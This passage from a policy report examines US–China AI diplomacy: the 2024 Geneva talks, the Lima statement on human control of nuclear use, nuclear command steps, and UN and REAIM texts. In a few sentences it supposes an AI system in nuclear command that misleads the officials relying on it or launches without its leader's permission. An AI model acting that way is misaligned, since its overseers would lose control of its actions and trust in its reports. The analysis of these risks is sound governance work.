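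The explanation based on the delegations comes from Brookings, another Washington think tank. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion turned to politics and trade as a result. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes the teams in much the same way.

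The readouts fit this account poorly. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with science, industry, economic planning or the internet, and the CAC oversees TC260, the committee behind China's AI safety framework. These bodies may have sent international relations staff rather than engineers, but the readouts give no names below the chairs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also contradicts the account of the American side, arguing that generalists from the NSC and the diplomatic service staffed the channel and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva". If that is right, the delegations were quite well matched, and neither could have held the detailed conversation that Washington wanted.

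China's foreign ministry has an arms control department that handles international negotiations on AI, but the Chinese chair came from the department responsible for relations with the United States. Geopolitechs took this as a sign that Beijing's main concern was the relationship, with AI safety second. If so, the Chinese team's make-up reflected what Beijing wanted to discuss, and sending engineers to match the Americans would not have helped much without different instructions.

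Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the Biden-era talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The two advance notices support his account. Either the diplomats had not agreed on what the meeting was about, or they had agreed on a phrase vague enough to cover their disagreement.

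The United States had been tightening export controls on China before the talks. Washington issued its first big set of chip restrictions in October 2022 and updated them a year later. In August 2023 Biden also restricted American investment in Chinese AI. After meeting Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Bangkok in early 2024, Sullivan said another round of export restrictions was on its way, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. Shortly before the Geneva talks, Reuters reported that Washington might extend the controls from chips to the most advanced AI models themselves. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, predicted that the controls would remain "a sore point" in any later round of talks.

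An obvious trade was for Washington to ease its chip controls in return for Beijing's promise of stronger safety measures. Singer says that this "chips for safety" trade was rejected in 2024, and he thinks it should be rejected again. It made little sense for Washington, which would have given up a control it could enforce itself in return for promises it could not easily check.

Export controls are hard to separate from the two sides' different ideas of risk. American officials treated the controls as a change of subject. But Beijing counts supply cut-offs among the risks of AI, so a Chinese official who raised chip controls may have thought they were part of the agenda.

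A few documents would help settle the matter. The messages exchanged before the meeting would show whether Chinese diplomats had asked to discuss export controls and how the Americans had replied. A list of names and job titles would show whether the Chinese ministries had sent specialists. Minutes would be more useful than either. If they show that the Chinese officials discussed model testing in detail and stopped only when the Americans refused to talk about chips, the export controls were the obstacle. If they show that the officials could not answer technical questions, the obstacle was the delegation's lack of expertise. If they show that the officials answered well and argued that the danger was remote, the two sides disagreed about risk.

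Later events offer only a partial test. In Lima, the two presidents agreed on human control over nuclear use while the chip controls were still in place and the two countries had no common view of AI's dangers, so neither obstacle prevented all agreement. Both may matter more in an open-ended discussion, where each side can raise whatever bothers it most. The 2026 talks are also hard to compare with Geneva, because opinion in China had changed by then. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic called the results similar to his company's.

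For now, export controls look like the best explanation of how the talks went. They appear in the Chinese readout and in attendees' recollections, and Beijing was already complaining about them before it agreed to talk. The disagreement about risk helps explain why Chinese officials felt entitled to raise them. Blaming the choice of delegates is the weakest of the three explanations, because those who do so disagree about whom the Americans sent.

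### The second round that never met

Sullivan visited Beijing from 27 to 29 August 2024, and the two governments agreed to talk about AI again but gave no date. They would do so "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that they had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks".

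Neither side had changed its position on technology. On the flight out, Sullivan had argued that the chip controls were working despite some loopholes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024). Wang urged him to end the "suppression" of Chinese science and technology. Sullivan described a "vigorous give-and-take" on the subject that left some disagreements unresolved.

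Biden left office the following January without a second round, and officials on both sides appear never to have said why. Timing was probably a large part of the reason. Less than five months remained, with a presidential election in the middle, and Sullivan said that Chinese officials regarded elections and transitions as sensitive periods. AI also doesn't seem to have been among Sullivan's main priorities. When a Chinese journalist asked what he would concentrate on until January, he named the drug trade and contacts between the two militaries, then "other issues" such as Taiwan and the South China Sea, but not AI. Beijing had little reason to hurry, since the Americans were still refusing to negotiate about chips and might soon have a different president. RSIS had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

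Asia Society argues that the channel did not outlast the change of president because it depended on diplomats and NSC staff and was not backed by a technical institution with authority over advanced models. Center's post as envoy ended too. A permanent office might have preserved the contacts and the notes. But Gewirtz recalls senior members of the new administration, including Vice-President JD Vance, openly mocking the idea of AI safety, and no office could have continued talks that its government did not want.

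## The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024

The AI talks stopped after Geneva, but American and Chinese officials kept working on a single sentence about nuclear weapons and had it ready for Biden's last meeting with Xi.

### The negotiation

The idea behind the statement dates from about 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that governments affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In mid-2021 Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States adopt this as policy. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalls that Defense Department officials found the suggestion "weird" and asked why anyone would let AI decide. The commitment still went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy, and McGuire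 thinks this was partly because the department had "bigger fish to fry". Pranay Vaddi, Biden's senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, says the administration then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from Beijing.

Before the Woodside summit, newspapers reported that Biden wanted an agreement to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command and control, or at least a formal dialogue on the subject. He got neither, and his aides said only that Sullivan would go on discussing it with Wang Yi. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out that the two governments had hardly talked about military AI before. Washington had also made the promise on its own already, so it had nothing left to offer in exchange for China's. Lawfare adds that Beijing may have thought less of the idea simply because an adversary had proposed it, a bias known as reactive devaluation.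 Other states were hesitant too, and that same month Washington dropped a nuclear clause from its own declaration on military AI because they were not ready to endorse it.

Press reports from Lima described months of Chinese resistance, mostly to broader talks on nuclear arsenals. *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt) describes an American push for these talks, which Beijing had long avoided. Officials held one brief round in November 2023, and then the talks stalled. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) adds that China had also resisted making a public declaration on AI and nuclear launches.

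The best evidence of resistance to the sentence itself comes from Sullivan, who has said that it took more than a year to negotiate. He writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" on security matters. He also mentions that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Accepting the wording in a bilateral deal with Washington would reveal a disagreement between China and Russia, which would be awkward for China and may explain part of the delay.

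In Lima a reporter asked Sullivan how imminent the threat was. He replied that he didn't think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the longer-term risk that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces", according to the White House transcript. On that account, much of the value lay in agreeing on something at all, and the principle was a convenient place to start. Beijing had declined to endorse a text with a similar principle at a summit in Seoul that autumn, and when another reporter asked whether its position had changed, Sullivan told him to ask the Chinese.

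He still described the sentence in those terms in 2026, when he told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI". Vaddi is more cautious. He told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into two readouts counts as a win in nuclear diplomacy with China, but added, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". The wording of the American readout supports Vaddi. Sullivan had promised reporters an agreement, but the readout records that the leaders "affirmed" a need, and two governments can affirm what each already believes without promising each other anything.

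### The English and Chinese texts

Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the Chinese readout, by Han and Yang, on the day of the meeting. An official English version appears in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024). That version shares thirteen consecutive words with the White House readout, from "the need to maintain" to "nuclear weapons", but the rest of the passage on AI differs. Diplomats had almost certainly agreed on the shared words in advance.

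| | American readout | Chinese readout | Official English version of the Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "affirmed the need" | 应 ("should") | "stressed the need" |
| What to maintain | "human control" | 由人类控制 ("control by humans") | "human control" |
| Control over what | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 核武器使用的决定 ("the decision on the use of nuclear weapons") | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
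| AI risks and AI safety | The leaders affirmed the need to address risks and improve safety | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Military AI in general | Develop it in "a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Chinese wording is slightly ambiguous. The phrase 维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 most naturally means maintaining human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it could also mean upholding an existing decision that humans control their use. The official English version supports the first reading. In a treaty, lawyers would have rewritten the phrase, since both language versions usually have equal force.

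Both governments' readouts place the sentence on nuclear weapons in a passage about AI, but the sentence itself doesn't mention AI. Read alone, it rules out any machine that decides by itself, including one without AI, such as a simple circuit that fires missiles when ground sensors register nuclear explosions. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a two-paragraph news item on the Chinese government's website, refers to human control "instead of AI", which might allow such a circuit. The difference probably doesn't matter much today, but a lawyer drafting a treaty would have to choose between the two wordings.

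The omissions in the Chinese readout resemble those at Woodside, where Beijing also wrote about cooperation on AI and left out risk. The omission of the sentence on military AI is harder to explain, because Beijing had asked major powers to be prudent in that field a year earlier, in its own Global AI Governance Initiative. Beijing may have been willing to give that advice to everyone but reluctant to be seen giving Washington an assurance. The nuclear sentence is the only statement about a specific danger that appears in both readouts.

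### From sensor to launch

A decision to use nuclear weapons is one step in a longer process. In simplified form, a government that thinks it is under attack goes through seven steps:

1. **Sensing.** Satellites and radars pick up signs of a missile launch.
2. **Warning assessment.** Officers judge whether the signs are real, how large the attack is and where it is heading.
3. **Options.** Military staff set out possible responses, including waiting.
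4. **Advice.** Commanders and senior officials tell the leader what they recommend.
5. **Decision.** The leader chooses whether to use nuclear weapons.
6. **Transmission.** An order goes out with codes that prove it is genuine.
7. **Launch.** Crews check the codes and fire.

A state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people that carry out these steps. The Lima sentence covers step five, but AI could be used at any step. It could distinguish a missile plume from reflected sunlight, estimate the chance that a warning is false, draft strike options or route an order around damaged equipment.

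The other steps can matter just as much. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer working at step two, judged the report to be a false alarm and told his superiors so. If the Soviet Union had replaced him with software that passed the warning on, its leaders would still have decided whether to launch, so the Lima sentence, had it existed, would not have covered the change.

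A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the warning. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The daily chance of a real attack that the system detects is 0.0001 × 0.99, or about 0.0001, while the chance of a false alarm is about 0.001, ten times as high. So when the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is only about 9 per cent. A president who has heard that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks could easily take the alarm as near proof, and would then be badly misinformed despite having full control over the decision.

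The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* argues that American forces are set up so that a president could have ten minutes between the first warning and the explosions. With so little time, he has to rely on whatever the earlier steps produce.

The same arithmetic also supports using AI in the warning system. If better software cut false alarms to one day in 100,000, about 91 per cent of alarms would mean a real attack. McGuire expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection, and he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". He thinks the restriction should apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons, not to the systems that support it.

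Several news reports nevertheless described a much broader promise. The Los Angeles Times wrote that both sides agreed to keep AI out of "the command and control of nuclear weapons", which would cover all seven steps. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* and heise online's *USA and China* each summarised the agreement as denying AI control over the weapons or weapons systems, but also gave the narrower wording about the decision to use them. Nover wrote of decisions to "deploy" nuclear weapons, but in arms control that means stationing them, which happens routinely in peacetime. Renshaw and Hunnicutt kept closer to the text, writing about decisions to use the weapons.

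These differences would affect what counts as a breach. If China installed an AI system to sort radar signals, it would break the promise that the Los Angeles Times described, but not the one in the readouts. The same is true of the United States, where Congress was about to endorse that kind of system.

Even at step five, the sentence leaves at least two questions open. It does not specify which human must decide, so a junior officer in a bunker would satisfy it as well as a president would. It also doesn't settle whether a leader can decide in advance, for example by ordering a machine to fire if the capital is destroyed and nobody answers the telephone. The leader would have made the decision, but without knowing the circumstances in which the machine would act on it. The Soviet Union built a similar system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to ensure it could retaliate after its leaders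 were dead. By most accounts that system kept a few officers in the final step, so it would probably comply, but some might argue that a version without them would too.

### American policy before and after Lima

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* goes well beyond step five. It commits the department to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers the steps before the decision, and "executing" those after it. The Lima sentence leaves out decisions to end nuclear use. An order to stop might be difficult to deliver once a war had damaged communications.

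"In the loop" has a fairly definite meaning in American military usage. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), the Pentagon adopted a definition in 2012 for weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise the targets they engage. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts unless somebody stops it. "Human control", the phrase used in Lima, could cover either arrangement.

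The review's main weakness is the word "critical". An officer who checks an AI system's final warning is clearly taking a critical action. It is less clear whether an engineer is doing so when setting the threshold at which the system ignores a radar echo, although that threshold may determine whether the officer sees anything. The department presumably decides for itself which actions are critical.

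A promise to keep a human in the loop means more if that person has time to decide. The review says that reliable sensors would allow "a deliberative process" and that the most plausible scenarios would leave time for full deliberation. The United States keeps the ability to launch while under attack but does not rely on it, because its forces are meant to survive a first strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the administration some credit for this but objects that the option to launch within minutes remains.

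Five weeks after Lima, on 23 December 2024, Biden signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which included Congress's own provision on AI and nuclear weapons. The act had passed the House by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* first states Congress's view that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and communications and make planning more efficient. It then declares it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and names three: the proper functioning of the weapons, the checking of orders from command authorities, and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

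| Step | Lima sentence, 2024 | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Section 1638, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Not covered | Human in the loop where critical | AI welcome in early-warning networks |
| Warning assessment | Not covered | Human in the loop where critical | AI welcome in early-warning networks |
| Options | Not covered | Human in the loop where critical | AI welcome in planning |
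| Advice | Not covered | Human in the loop where critical | Not mentioned |
| Decision | Human control | Human in the loop | Takes for granted that the president decides |
| Transmission | Not covered | Human in the loop where critical | AI should not compromise the checking of orders |
| Launch | Not covered | Human in the loop where critical | Positive human actions required |

Read literally, the Lima sentence covers human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and Section 1638 covers the steps after that decision, so the two hardly overlap. The review covers both, and is the only one of the three that also calls for human involvement in the steps that shape what a president believes is happening.

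The review and the statute are not strongly binding either. A new administration can rewrite the review. Section 1638 is part of an act of Congress, but it sets out what AI "should not" do and provides no penalty. A later president can also replace the national security memorandum Biden issued in October 2024, which, according to Nover, prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures.

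The Trump administration has so far kept the policy. In its national report for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The wording, quoted by the Arms Control Association, is close to that of 2022 but omits the phrase "all actions critical to". The omission might only be for brevity, or it might give the Pentagon more freedom to decide where in the process to involve a human.

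The United States probably got China's consent by asking for a narrower commitment than it had made itself. Before Woodside, it reportedly wanted to keep autonomy out of all nuclear command and control, though those reports may have been as imprecise as the later ones. The Seoul text that China declined to endorse covers informing and executing decisions as well as making them. Vaddi describes the Lima sentence as "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the American policy. If the United States did ask for less, China may not have changed its position between Seoul and Lima, because it could consistently reject the broad version and accept the narrow one.

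### Chinese policy and practice

China has long had a policy of no first use, meaning it would use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, it repeated the policy and pledged to keep its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security" (Liang, 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*).

Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that the white paper, unlike its 1995 and 2005 predecessors, has a full chapter on emerging fields, including AI. According to the Arms Control Association, Beijing wrote in the white paper that human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions.

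This is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers weapons systems and not just a decision. It may also be weaker, because a commander can take responsibility afterward for what a machine did without having controlled it at the time. The passage the Arms Control Association quotes does not mention nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether Beijing meant to expand on Lima or was writing about military AI in general.

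Much less is public about what China does. It has not formally disclosed the size of its arsenal, and Vaddi calls the way each military is adopting AI "a well-kept secret". Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports this finding and says she still saw the principle of human control as an important point of agreement. The two are compatible because a government can use AI for warning, planning and communications and still leave the decision to a person.

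The pressure to use AI in this way is probably growing in China. Liang reports that, according to American intelligence, China has put missiles in about a third of the silos at its new bases. Renshaw and Hunnicutt cite a Pentagon forecast that much of the Chinese force will be at higher readiness by 2030. Chinese academics call such assessments exaggerated. In July 2026, China carried out its third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and one in 2024.

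Silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a government that relies on them may come to want the ability to launch on warning. It would then have minutes to judge whether a warning was genuine, which is the kind of task where software looks most attractive. China could go far toward launching on warning with software's help and still comply with the Lima statement. It could also consider such a launch consistent with no first use if it believed the other side had already launched.

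### Why both governments accepted it

Both governments want their political leaders to control nuclear weapons. In the United States only the president can order their use, and both the posture review and Section 1638 refer explicitly to the president's decisions. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and a machine that could start a nuclear war without him would take away the most important decision he might ever have to make. The Chinese Communist Party has insisted since before 1949 that it commands the army, so it can object to a launch it did not order without adopting an American theory of AI risk.

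Fear of accidents also gives each government a reason to keep nuclear weapons under human control. A false launch would bring retaliation on the country that made the mistake, so each government would want to prevent one even if its rival did nothing. Each also has a reason to want the statement from the other side, because it would be the target of the other's mistake.

Both sides also stood to gain in reputation. Sullivan presented the statement as evidence that two competitors could manage risk responsibly. It was also China's first such statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), so Xi could claim some of the credit. At the same meeting, Xi criticised American chip controls and Biden defended them.

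Above all, the sentence required little of either government. Washington had been following a stricter rule for two years. Beijing's doctrine of retaliation did not depend on speed, and it did not have to disclose a warhead or accept an inspector. It could also give the Americans an agreement that mentioned nuclear weapons while continuing to refuse talks about its arsenal. In 2023 Chinese officials would not discuss limits on their nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, and the Lima sentence did not require them to start.

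China's partnership with Russia and its distrust of American proposals made the statement harder to accept than it looked, which helps explain why China did not agree to it at Woodside. Beijing has not explained why it finally agreed with a president who had two months left in office. Xi told Biden that he wanted a smooth transition and was ready to work with the new administration, so he may have wanted to leave a small success on record for Trump to build on.

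The two governments did not have to agree about AI to support this sentence. An American official could support it because he feared a misaligned system that would mislead the people relying on it, and a Chinese official because he feared an insubordinate one that would launch without the leader's permission. They would disagree about the earlier steps. The American official's concern would require limits on the warning system too, while a human at step five would be enough to address the Chinese official's.

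### Has the statement changed anything?

There is no public evidence that the statement has changed how either country runs its nuclear forces. It ruled out giving AI the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Sullivan himself said neither country was about to do. No government has announced cancelling a programme or rewriting a procedure because of it. The Arms Control Association wrote in July 2026 that the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones were not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control.

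Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the criticism further in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The paper argues that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting an algorithm decide on its own to launch, though none has done so in a formal commitment. It also argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on how organisations take it into their training, doctrine and routines. A general staff could gradually come to trust a warning system that has never been wrong, without anyone deciding to hand over control. On this view, the Lima sentence may even do some harm, by letting governments claim to have dealt with the problem when they have dealt only with its least likely form.

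Defenders of the statement reply that later negotiators no longer have to debate whether humans should decide, and can start on what human control requires. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals of this kind through a long-running US–China dialogue on AI and security. Jiang wants an explicit rule that AI may not independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Both proposals would fill a gap in the Lima statement, which covers only each country's own decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that blinded the other side's radars would not violate it, even if the attack frightened that side into launching.

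Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The request is sensible and shows how little the sentence settles, but it would have been hard to make if Beijing had never used the words. Officials have also returned to the principle in China's white paper and the 2026 American report.

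Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for any agreement of this kind to last. Perry World House considers this overstated. It argues that what matters for risk reduction is how fast militaries can absorb the technology, and that they absorb it slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years.

On the public evidence, the critics are right that the statement did not change behaviour, though a change inside such secret systems would be difficult to see. The defenders are probably right that it has been useful to people drafting the next proposal. It did not bring about more talks by itself. The Trump administration let the dialogue drop in 2025 and resumed it only after Mythos had alarmed both governments. The statement may also have made it slightly harder for either government to automate its launch decision, since doing so would now contradict its own published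 words. That would be embarrassing in peacetime, but it is unlikely to stop a government that believes its leaders could be killed before they can give an order.

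## The same principle in UN and other multilateral texts

Washington and Beijing agreed on the Lima sentence bilaterally. When other governments have included human control over nuclear use in a text, at least one of the two has refused to endorse that text, and in 2025 both withheld their support. They agreed more easily on civilian AI, at least for a while.

### Two UN resolutions on civilian AI

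The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the March resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China led the July resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Such resolutions are recommendations and create no duty under international law.

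The American text calls on governments to promote testing and risk assessment before systems go into use, and to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese text calls on richer countries to share training, infrastructure and know-how. It also calls for an open, non-discriminatory business environment.

Neither resolution required a common definition of risk. Both leave out military AI, where the two governments have the most to fear from each other. The American resolution lists desirable qualities, such as reliable, explainable and human-centric, rather than dangers. A government can want all of these without saying what would go wrong if they were missing. The Chinese resolution reuses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and adds no list of hazards. China's standards committee counts supply cut-offs among the risks of AI, but the resolution reflects that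 concern only in the line about an open business environment. Washington could support that line as a general goal, while Beijing could cite it against the chip controls.

That consensus had ended by November 2026, when a UN committee approved another draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft, which endorses the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI. The dispute was at least partly about who should host those discussions, a question the two 2024 resolutions had largely left open.

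### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Governments that endorse it make a political commitment to, among other things, review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who use the systems, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also contained a clause on human control over nuclear use, worded much like the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but Washington dropped that clause from the final version in November 2023.

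China has not endorsed the final version either, so the nuclear clause cannot be the whole explanation. The United States had released the first version at the 2023 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where China endorsed a separate and much vaguer "call to action" on military AI from the hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea.

The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". Governments that adopted it agreed to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. The blueprint is not legally binding and sets no penalty for violations. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The United States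 adopted it, but China did not, and the Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately comment.

GZERO Media cites experts who said that China had already signalled to the UN that powerful weapons systems should stay under human control but had avoided "official and direct pronouncements" on nuclear decisions. Beijing made such a pronouncement two months later in Lima. But China may have objected to some other part of the blueprint, which also required military AI to comply with international law and called for it to be "ethical and human-centric".

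The third summit was postponed, according to SIPRI, and took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. This time neither the United States nor China joined the declaration, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported. China still sent a delegation, led by Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. Li explained China's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and urged all countries to be prudent. Beijing was evidently willing to discuss the principle without endorsing the summit's version of it. The next summit will be in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

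### The 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command

Mexico brought the nuclear question to the General Assembly in 2025. It began consultations in July and submitted a draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the United Nations record of the draft. None of the six countries has nuclear weapons. Mexico's delegate told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the draft would cost nothing and create no new body, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

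The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs, the first three of which apply until nuclear weapons are abolished:

1. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons (NC3), including systems that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" that control, and ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks them to inform relevant forums, voluntarily and without harm to national security, about how they carry the policies out.
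3. It stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which governments would develop in the UN's disarmament bodies, at meetings of treaty parties and in other forums.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

This goes well beyond the Lima sentence. For example, a radar filter that discards faint signals without telling anyone would be compatible with the Lima sentence, but probably not with the first paragraph here. The word "demands" makes the text sound binding, but the resolution has no more legal force than any other recommendation.

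The preamble cites the Lima affirmation and urges other governments to make "similar explicit declarations". Unlike the Lima sentence, it also describes how the danger arises. AI could distort what decision-makers see and shorten the time they have to respond. It could malfunction, be hacked or "hallucinate" (produce plausible but false output), and people could trust it too much. Any of these could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. No UN text on AI has come much closer to a shared risk doctrine.

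Even some supporters of the resolution disputed that account. Switzerland voted for the text but abstained on the paragraph about technical failures. Its delegate said the paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks with those specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. He also wanted more about how AI might help prevent nuclear war, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan praised Mexico's efforts but abstained, saying the risks and opportunities needed a better balance. Egypt voted in favour but complained that Mexico had given up much of its ambition in search of agreement, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back".

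The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not among them, and every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS (2026), so China must have abstained.

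### How Washington and Beijing explained themselves

The United States explained its vote in a joint statement with France and Britain. The three governments objected that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, according to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They also repeated their commitment to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, a policy that overlaps considerably with the resolution they opposed. The statement shows that the Trump administration still accepted the full Biden-era formula in October 2025. The administration shortened it only later, in its report for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference.

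Washington was much blunter about a second resolution, on military AI in general. In 2024 it had voted for an earlier version, which the committee approved by 165 votes to 2, with only North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in opposing a new version, which the committee approved by 166 to 5. The new version included a modest practical step, which Klare describes as a three-day exchange of views among governments in 2026, followed by a summary from the UN's disarmament office.

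In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States nevertheless promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It said the resolution risked leading towards "centralized control" over a critical technology and over American soldiers, though it welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. The exchange of views went ahead anyway. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI. According to PressAfrik, the United States told the First Committee in October 2026 that the UN was not the right place to debate military "superintelligence".

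Beijing's reasons for abstaining are less clear, but its general position on the UN rules out Washington's reason. In an October 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that bodies such as the First Committee "must be strengthened, not weakened". It also rejected what it called misrepresentation of China's nuclear policy by "a few countries".

In their joint explanation of vote, France, Britain and the United States criticised a "significant and opaque build-up" by one nuclear-weapon state. They did not name it, but it can only be China. The United States also told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was the failure of China and Russia to engage, not a shortage of "conferences, working groups, or joint statements". A Chinese diplomat who supported more reporting on nuclear command would have given these critics another subject to raise.

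### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and forbids its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. The parties review the treaty about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The 2026 review conference was an obvious place to act on the Assembly's call for treaty parties to seek common understandings at their meetings.

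AI came up in the NPT review cycle, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) indicates. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the review conference ended in May without consensus. The conference therefore produced no agreed wording on AI in nuclear command for either government to accept or refuse. The lack of consensus affected every subject before the conference, so it is poor evidence of what the members think about AI.

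The table sets these texts beside the Lima sentence.

| Text | Date | Legal force | US position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Political commitment | Endorsed | Endorsed |
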